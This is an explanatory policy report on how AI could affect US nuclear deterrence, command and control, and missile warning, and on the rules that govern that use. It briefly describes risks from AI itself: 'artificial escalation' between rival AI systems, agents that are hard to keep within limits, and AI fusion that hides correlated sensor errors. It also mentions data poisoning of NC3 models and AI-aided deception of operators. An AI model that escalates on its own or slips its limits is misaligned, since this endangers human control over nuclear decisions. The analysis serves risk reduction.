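# Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons: the risks to deterrence and the policy options for the United States

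## What does nuclear deterrence depend on, and where does AI touch it?

Nuclear deterrence is the strategy of preventing an attack by convincing potential attackers that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), of the Federation of American Scientists, estimate that these states hold about 12,187 warheads. About 3,912 of these are on missiles or at bomber bases, and about 2,100 are on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

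Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect nuclear deterrence because deterrence depends on information. Leaders need to know whether an attack is under way, and they need confidence that an enemy cannot find all of their weapons. AI can make warnings better or worse, and it can help one state find another's hidden weapons.

### Second-strike capability

A threat of nuclear retaliation deters only if enough weapons would survive a nuclear attack to carry out the threat. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such an attack second-strike capability. The United States spreads this capability over three kinds of force, known together as the triad.

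Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are the quickest to fire and the easiest to find. The Air Force keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in underground silos around bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a summary for members of Congress. Air defences cannot stop the missiles, but an adversary knows where to aim because the silos do not move.

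Ballistic missile submarines take longer to launch their missiles than silos do, but an adversary cannot destroy a submerged submarine it cannot find. The Pentagon's 2010 review of nuclear policy called submarines the most survivable part of the triad. The Navy has 14, each with 20 missiles, and the dozen or so not in the repair yard carry around 1,000 warheads in total. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, but a president can move them forward in plain view as a warning and call them back. They have not stood on day-to-day alert since 1991, so the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* lists bombers in their peacetime posture as acutely vulnerable, along with the silos and the command system itself.

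An attack aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces, and not at its cities, is a counterforce strike. Typical targets are silos, bomber and submarine bases, and command centres. Pentagon planners have a formula that shows what such a strike does to the victim's ability to answer. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, the chance that a weapon achieves the intended damage is a product of four probabilities:

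damage expectancy = probability of damage on arrival × weapon reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of getting through defences

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike. If all four factors are 0.9, damage expectancy is about 0.66. If an enemy learns where the weapon is and survivability falls to 0.1, damage expectancy falls to about 0.07, even if the other three factors stay at 0.9. Submarines and mobile launchers (vehicles that carry and fire a missile and move to avoid detection) are designed to keep survivability high.

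### Why vulnerable weapons are dangerous in a crisis

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. A simple case shows how it fails. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, with three warheads on every missile, and no submarines. Whoever fires first can send 67 missiles, aim two warheads at each of the other side's silos, and still have 33 missiles in reserve. If the two are fighting a border war, neither leader may want a nuclear exchange, but both know that the side that waits may lose its whole force, and each knows that the other knows this. A report that the enemy is preparing to launch, even a false one, then gives both a reason to fire at once.

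Putting a single warhead on each missile removes much of this pressure, because an attacker then uses up at least one missile for each one it destroys. Submarines at sea remove more, since they could retaliate even if a strike destroyed every silo. The United States cut the Minuteman from three warheads to one to comply with New START, its last arms treaty with Russia. That treaty's limits ended in February 2026, and experts have since debated whether to put the extra warheads back on the missiles.

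Another response to vulnerability is launch on warning, which means firing a retaliatory strike after sensors report incoming missiles but before any land. US officials call their version "launch under attack". Launching this early saves silo missiles from destruction but relies on warning systems, which have produced false alarms. Crews cannot recall or disarm a ballistic missile after firing it.

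### From detection to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The time available to decide depends on where an attack comes from. Missiles would take around 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory and about half that from submarines near US shores, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out a minute-by-minute timetable for the longer case, with the president responding on warning of a Russian missile attack.

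Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute of launch. The data go to the warning centre in Colorado Springs, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces, and to the Pentagon's command centre. By minute 4, warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. The system calls for two sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, but the radars do not detect the missiles until some ten minutes after launch. The first assessment therefore rests on the satellites and any available intelligence. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, points out that a president under this time pressure might order a launch before the radars could provide any data.

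If confidence is medium or high, officers bring the president into an emergency conference between minutes 4 and 9, with whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options in about a minute. The president then has until about minute 17 to choose. A military aide carries a book of prepared strike plans. Officials simplified the book after President Carter complained that it was too dense to use quickly. The president can also wait or ask for a new plan, but planners would not have time to build a large one.

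To give the order, the president proves his or her identity by reading out a code from a card. The Pentagon turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and sends it by minute 20. Missile crews check its codes against their own and turn their keys together. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two of the five are enough to launch. The silo missiles leave between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. Submarines begin firing at around minute 35.

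Estimates differ on how much of this time the president would have. Blair's timetable allows about seven minutes. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, cites a figure of at most twelve, while Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* estimates two or three after crews have established that the attack is real. On Blair's schedule, missiles from a nearby submarine would land while the president was still deliberating.

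The deadline applies only if a president wants to fire the silo missiles before they are lost, or fears losing the means to give orders. Submarines can retaliate later, and a nuclear crisis that grew out of a conventional war might leave days to decide. But in an August 2026 speech, covered in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, the commander of Strategic Command, Adm. Richard Correll, warned that adversaries could use AI to speed up their targeting and cyberattacks in ways that leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation.

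### The five functions of command and control

The sensors, networks, people and procedures behind this sequence make up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe its requirement as "always/never", meaning that a launch must always be possible when the president orders it and must never happen by accident or without that order. The Pentagon divides NC3 into five functions.

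| Function | What it covers | In a missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on friendly and enemy forces and on world events | Satellites and radars detect and track the missiles |
| Planning | Drawing up and revising plans for using nuclear and other forces | Planners have already prepared the president's options |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on using or moving nuclear weapons | The president confers with advisers and chooses |
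| Force direction | Carrying out orders to fire, stop or disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use | The Pentagon sends the order and crews check it |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces | Crews and missiles are ready before the crisis begins |

NC3 has no clear boundary. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, put the number of separate US systems at more than 200 and note that most also serve conventional forces. Software that an intelligence office adopts for ordinary military work can therefore affect what a president hears in a nuclear crisis.

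### Four kinds of AI

The term "AI" covers techniques that fail in different ways. Since an executive order of September 2026, US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, but the new term does not distinguish between these techniques either.

The oldest automation in nuclear systems applies fixed rules written by engineers, and many people would not call it AI. US warning systems already raise an alert when sensor readings pass preset thresholds, and other software tracks the readiness of forces or composes a launch message after a person has decided to launch. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system deployed in 1985. After a first strike, Perimeter's command missiles would have flown over the damage and broadcast the launch order to surviving forces. Experts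 can inspect fixed rules line by line, but the rules handle only situations their writers foresaw.

Developers train a classifier on many labelled images or signals so that it learns to sort new ones, such as distinguishing a launcher from a lorry or a warhead from a decoy. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses such software to analyse imagery. A classifier can find patterns that no engineer could write down, which also makes it hard to establish why it gave a particular answer. It is least dependable on cases unlike its training examples.

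Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply. A staff officer could use one to summarise intelligence or draft options. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), who led the Pentagon's early AI work as a lieutenant general, worries that an analyst outside the nuclear chain of command may use a model for an assessment that feeds into another, and that leaders may never learn that a machine shaped what they are reading.

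AI agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions. They are usually language models with access to other software, so they can search databases, run programs and send messages to reach a goal, with little or no supervision. Shanahan considers them an enormous risk in nuclear operations because it is much harder to enforce limits on what an agent does than to give it a task.

US early-warning systems are still semi-automated. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) expects newer AI to change how these systems process, verify and present information. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe the extent of AI use in the world's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as increasingly uncertain.

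### The Future of Life Institute's brief of 2023

In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a survey of existing research. It set out its own position on 14 November in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), which identifies four ways AI could make nuclear war more likely.

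The first is the use of AI inside NC3. Chaudhry and Klein expect such systems to make mistakes, because states have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so developers have almost no real data to train on. They doubt that people would catch the mistakes, because officers tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) and nobody can trace a complex model's reasoning in the few minutes of a missile's flight. They also describe "artificial escalation", in which rival states' AI systems respond to one another's moves with increasing force, while commanders defer to the machines for fear of being slower than the enemy.

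The second channel is surveillance, where AI can speed the analysis of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) data and so help a state find mobile launchers and other hidden forces. Chaudhry and Klein stress that imagined advances matter as well as real ones, because a government that believes its rival can see all its weapons may build more or use the ones it has before it loses them.

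The third channel is cyberattack. AI could help attackers find unknown flaws in nuclear systems and deceive or blackmail the people who run them. If NC3 used AI, attackers could also tamper with its training data, a technique called data poisoning. The fourth channel is disinformation. A convincing fake video that seemed to signal a nuclear attack could reach leaders who had no time to check it.

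Chaudhry and Klein made six recommendations to the US government:

1. Limit the use of AI in NC3, and set criteria for "meaningful human control", under which a person has the time, information and understanding to decide otherwise.
2. Require meaningful human control by law for any potentially lethal use of conventional weapons.
3. Renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, and expand crisis hotlines with adversaries.
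4. Lead internationally by adopting best practices for military AI, strengthening the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reinforcing the norms behind the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.
5. Set strict procurement standards for military AI, with audits and adversarial testing before purchase.
6. Fund technical research on managing the risks of AI in NC3, including ways to verify that intelligence is authentic.

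They also proposed an auditing and licensing regime for advanced civilian AI, because commercial systems could produce disinformation and cyberattacks too.

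## How does the United States use AI in nuclear operations today, and under what rules?

The US military uses machine learning to sort satellite images that feed nuclear targeting, and Strategic Command is developing software to help leaders decide under time pressure. The government has not published a full account of either. Most details of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are classified, and the Pentagon does not have to list its individual projects in the yearly inventory of AI uses that civilian agencies publish, so outsiders rely on commanders' speeches, former officials and a few congressional audits.

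### Strategic Command's account

Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, made the fullest public remarks on the subject at an intelligence conference in Omaha in October 2024. He argued that the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system had to become more resilient against adversaries and that AI and machine learning were part of the update (Breaking Defense, 2024). The existing system is decades old, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* cited an overwhelming flow of sensor data among the pressures on it. "AI will enhance our decision-making capabilities," Cotton said. "But we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us."

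In the same speech, Cotton said the command was developing "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools" for complex situations where time is short, according to 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI*. A decision-support system analyses information or proposes options but does not act. Cotton said the tools were for "our leaders", which could mean a president in an emergency conference or staff officers in Omaha working out where to send bombers.

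Cotton was firmest about launch authority, telling reporters in August 2024 that US strategic forces prohibit the use of AI to authorise nuclear operations and that China and Russia might not (The Washington Times, 2024). That November, Cotton told an audience that Strategic Command did not have and never would have a "WOPR", the computer that controls US missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames*. These assurances cover the decision to use nuclear weapons but leave room for AI in most of the work that comes before it.

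Correll, Cotton's successor, presented AI as one part of a much larger rebuilding programme at the command's annual symposium in August 2026. Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that the Pentagon is replacing all three legs of the triad at once while modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. Correll also called for coordinating autonomous systems with human control and protecting the integrity of the information used in operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

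The Congressional Budget Office expects US nuclear forces to cost nearly $1 trillion over a decade. The money for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) will buy new missile-warning satellites, a new airborne command post and new aircraft to relay orders to submarines. Some proposals would also bring into the network commercial systems that were not built to nuclear standards of reliability.

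### Where AI enters the nuclear mission

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, sorts the ways AI could enter nuclear systems into eight categories. It came out of a February 2026 meeting in Washington of more than 60 officials, engineers and nuclear specialists, which the Future of Life Institute helped to fund. Participants agreed that AI is already present in parts of NC3, but the categories describe possible uses and are not an inventory of current ones. The right-hand column below adds what officials and specialists have disclosed about US practice.

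| Category | What AI could do | Disclosed US use |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate how warheads explode and age | Los Alamos National Laboratory began running OpenAI models on a supercomputer in 2025 |
| Situation monitoring | Combine data from many sensors, including those that detect launches | Machine learning for satellite images; heavy automation, mostly of older kinds, for missile warning |
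| Decision-making | Support emergency conferences and advise leaders | Decision-support tools in development |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans and target lists | Images sorted by machine learning; modelling tools for bomber routes |
| Communications | Route messages and find new paths when links fail | No public confirmation |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict breakdowns | No public confirmation |
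| Force management | Help with training, logistics and deployments | Software that tracks the readiness of forces |
| Force direction | Anything from sturdier communications to automated launch | Strategic Command prohibits AI from authorising nuclear operations |

Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, described several of these uses in an essay for the meeting. The clearest example is at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the military. It receives far more pictures than people can examine, so machine learning does much of the initial processing. Much US targeting, both nuclear and conventional, relies on those pictures. Long sees no sign that using machine learning this way has caused dangerous results, and thinks it could prevent mistakes such as the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in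 Belgrade in 1999.

That record is reassuring about conventional strikes, where mistakes are discovered, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear plans, because a wrong entry on a nuclear target list could go unnoticed for years.

Long imagines changing the president's book of strike plans in small steps. Officials might first put the same pages on a tablet, then add three-dimensional displays, links to databases, and software that guesses what the president is trying to find out. The last version would recommend courses of action, with arguments for and against each. Long considers every step potentially reasonable but thinks each probably adds risk, since researchers know little about how advanced AI affects human judgement. Cotton's rule that AI must never make the decision would permit all of these steps, including the recommendations.

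Some software could also act after the president has decided. If a missile failed at launch, AI could look for another to cover the same target, check whether moving it would leave a different target uncovered, and reassign it. Long notes that this might let a country keep fewer weapons, but considers it one of the riskier uses of AI even if the software needed the same authorisation as a human operator. Long sees much less risk in using AI to restore broken communications so that a valid order still reaches its crew.

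### The "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The department was to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", which include Strategic Command. Hegseth told officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems, which do not reliably behave as intended. Project Grant, one of the seven leading projects in Hegseth's AI strategy, aims to make deterrence more dynamic, but its public description does not specify whether that includes nuclear deterrence.

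Several people at the February meeting thought speed was the wrong goal for nuclear decisions. One panellist argued that delay can help calm a crisis, because messages between governments take time and leave room for restraint.

The department seems to be pushing AI harder in other areas than in nuclear operations. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that AI for nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons. The two noted that some nuclear work continues, such as AI to defend NC3 against cyberattack, and that the military had recently used AI in Iran to support planning and intelligence analysis.

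Their judgement fits the sparse public evidence, but AI can still enter nuclear operations even if specifically nuclear AI is a low priority. Intelligence analysis is one of the areas adopting AI fastest, and Shanahan's worry about machine-written assessments being passed up the chain of command applies there even if Strategic Command has bought no new tools.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare outside review of the Pentagon's AI projects. The GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the more than 300 projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance, and compared their answers with six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021. Four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether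 anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its 10 posts.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 cases cannot represent 300. But the officials in charge could not always confirm that the continuous monitoring included in the principles would happen. Such monitoring is one of the few safeguards that could reveal a fault before a crisis does.

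### The rules and their legal weight

Four US documents limit AI in ways that affect nuclear weapons. The executive branch issued three of them and can change those without a vote in Congress.

| Rule | What it rules out | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Leaving people out of actions critical to a president's nuclear decision | The executive branch, as policy | The president or the defense secretary | No known withdrawal |
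| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons that do not allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Defense Department | The secretary or deputy secretary | In force, with a revision overdue |
| National security framework on AI (October 2024) | Using AI to leave people out of the same nuclear actions | Agencies using AI for national security | The president | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA, section 1638 | Nothing enforceable; it declares a policy | The government, with no penalty attached | Congress | In force |

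The Biden administration made the most direct commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers warning and advice as well as the launch order. But the review did not define "critical." An officer receiving a missile warning probably counts, while an analyst using AI to write a summary that reaches that officer indirectly may not.

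The October 2024 framework turned this promise into a prohibition by barring agencies from using AI to remove a human from those same nuclear actions. The Biden administration published it with National Security Memorandum 25, an order on AI in national security. On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Trump did not name the framework, but the rescission also covered it because it was guidance written under the old memorandum.

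The public text of Trump's replacement memorandum never mentions nuclear weapons. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both within 90 days, and either could contain a nuclear prohibition that the public cannot see. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, protested in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

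The memorandum also asks for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A person could meet that standard by intervening after the system had acted, whereas a human in the loop approves the action first. But the memorandum also requires AI to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. That would rule out a machine that launched weapons on its own, but not one that influenced the president's choice.

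The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive is a general rule for weapons. It requires designers to make autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review the design of most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, both before the department develops them and before it fields them. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need.

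The directive therefore regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, although Pentagon officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be true in practice, but the directive does not require it.

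The directive's bigger gap for nuclear operations is its scope. Software that detects a missile launch, sorts images or drafts strike options is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, the directive could cover some targeting software it now excludes, though probably not missile-warning software.

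Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive, with a review every year afterwards. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to ask Hegseth what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a revised directive by early December. The fiscal 2024 NDAA requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change.

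In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine also raises the possibility of fully autonomous systems, while warning that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Bloomberg's account contains nothing specific to nuclear weapons, and the doctrine describes a possible future, not a change in current practice. But under the doctrine, human monitoring could replace prior approval, which the 2022 nuclear promise does not allow.

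In section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It listed these safeguards as the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes this as a directive to keep nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, which is stronger than the wording supports. The section's title, recorded in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in the AGORA database of AI laws, begins "Sense of Congress", which normally marks an opinion rather than a command. The principle of "positive human actions" also covers carrying out the president's decision but not the advice behind it.

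Section 1638 has no number or prohibition comparable to the minimum Congress set for land-based missiles. The fiscal 2026 NDAA put that minimum of 400 missiles into the permanent US Code, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains, and the Air Force would break the law if it deployed fewer. Bills to forbid autonomous nuclear launch had not become law by December 2026. Section 1638's advantage over the other three documents is that a president cannot rescind it.

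### Can a supplier limit nuclear use?

Private companies build the most capable AI models, so a company could try to use its contracts to restrict the use of its models in nuclear operations, even where government policy has no rule. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how much a supplier can restrict.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. Hegseth's January strategy had told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both restrictions. Neither was specifically about nuclear weapons, although the second would cover a system that could launch them on its own.

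Nuclear attack still came up in the talks. According to a Pentagon official, the department asked whether it could use Claude to help stop an intercontinental missile heading for the United States, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon could call the company to work something out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to allow missile defence. Whichever version is right, the Pentagon's objection is easy to understand, because there is no time to negotiate with a supplier while a missile is in flight.

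When Anthropic refused to give way by the 27 February 2026 deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. The litigation concerned how the government could punish a supplier, and it did not give Anthropic a right to make the Pentagon accept its terms.

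OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the Anthropic talks collapsed. It published a clause that prohibits its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause adds little to existing policy, but OpenAI said the contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing, even if the Pentagon later loosens them. If so, the current version of Directive 3000.09 could still apply to OpenAI's models after the Pentagon revises it.

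Trump's June memorandum strengthened the government's position by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, writing for Mondaq, expect officials to turn these principles into contract requirements.

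Preventing companies from switching off software in a crisis makes sense for a system that must always work. The same policy discourages suppliers from insisting on their own limits, including limits stricter than the government's. A company can still refuse to sell, but the Pentagon can then turn to a competitor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for suppliers they consider necessary, so a company with a much better model than its rivals would keep some bargaining power.

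## Could AI raise the chance of a false alarm?

US policy allows AI in missile warning, where a mistake could reach the president within minutes. Since 1960, warning systems have produced several false alarms, reporting attacks that were not happening. People caught the error each time, usually by checking one source of information against another. AI could filter out more of the misleading signals that cause false alarms. It could also merge the sources that people now compare, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch.

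### Why the system uses two kinds of sensor

US warning crews check infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, against ground radars, which detect the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report on that year's incidents, called this pairing "a fundamental and critical design feature". Sunlight on clouds can resemble a rocket engine to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. Orbiting debris can produce an echo like a warhead's, but it has no burning engine for the satellites to detect. A single event of this kind is therefore unlikely to mislead both kinds of sensor.

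Operators cannot ignore every doubtful signal, because a system strict enough to reject them all would also miss real launches. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four incidents in that period reached senior commanders. In one, a radar at Mount Hebo mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. In another, Soviet forces fired missiles in training, and one briefly seemed to be heading for the United States. Computer and communications faults caused the other two. No alarm had ever led to the last stage, a conference that includes the president.

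### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. The United States had no infrared warning satellites in regular service, so it could not check the warning against a second kind of sensor. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere. But the site had opened four days before the alarm without the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms, which was not finished until July 1961, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*.

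Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that runs the warning centre in Colorado, called Greenland and had someone check the radar. Accounts differ on whether the mood was calm or close to panic. Scripps News reported that engineers then programmed the radar to change frequency faster than its pulses could travel to the moon and back.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack was running in a test on NORAD's computers and somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a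 collection of declassified documents, calls this still-common account a distortion.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Within minutes officers had checked the raw satellite data and the radars, and neither showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. There was no acute crisis with Moscow at the time, and some officers doubted the warning from the start. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its request failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

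Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, came within a minute of telephoning Carter during one of these alarms. An aide, William Odom, had called to report 250 Soviet missiles and then called again to report 2,200. In a third call, Brzezinski learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

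On that June night, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To confirm that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

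The officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different figures. They could make these comparisons because the satellites and coastal radars sent their data directly to every command post as well as through NORAD's computers. The error returned on 6 June, when NORAD reran the system to find the cause.

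NORAD changed the format of the test message and added software that checked outgoing warnings against the data behind them. SAC told its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. But that July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again, and warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

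On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Soviet ground radars did not confirm a launch. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellite's view and looked like rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers later added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit. US-Soviet relations were much worse than in 1979, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

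The moon misled the sensors in 1960, and the sun did in 1983. In 1979 and June 1980 the sensors worked properly, and the errors arose in the computers and communications equipment between the sensors and the officers. AI that combines sensor data would also sit between the sensors and the officers.

### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an alarm should change an officer's mind:

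chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the chance, before any alarm, of an attack in a given period, *d* is the share of attacks the system detects, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm in a period without an attack. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody knows the true value of *p*.

Suppose that an attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over 10 million days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

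In a crisis, the chance of an attack on any given day might rise to 1 in 1,000. Over 10 million such days, the same system would detect 9,900 attacks and still give about 1,000 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms would be real. Officers would be right to take an alarm more seriously than in peacetime, but about one in 11 would still be false, and officers would have more reason to act on those false alarms.

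Now suppose a second sensor has the same error rates, its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's, and officers treat an alarm as credible only if both agree. With the original, peacetime chance of an attack, the two sensors would together detect 98 of the 100 attacks, one fewer than a single sensor would. Both would give a false alarm on the same day once in 100 million days, so about 99.9% of double alarms would be real.

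### How one AI layer can undo the second sensor

The 99.9% figure depends on the sensors' errors being unrelated, and even a small overlap lowers it sharply. The table uses the same illustrative numbers and varies only the share of each sensor's false alarms that a common fault also causes in the other.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Double false alarms in 10 million days | Chance that a double alarm is real |
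|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 100 | 49% |
| All | 1,000 | 9% |

Engineers use the term "fusion" for combining data from several sensors. If one AI model combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment, a flaw in that model can affect how it reads both. The model might also learn that a faint radar echo usually means a missile when satellites have just reported a launch. It would then count the echo as confirmation, even though its reading of the echo was based largely on the satellite report. Officers looking only at the final assessment would see one strong warning, with no sign that the radar had added almost nothing.

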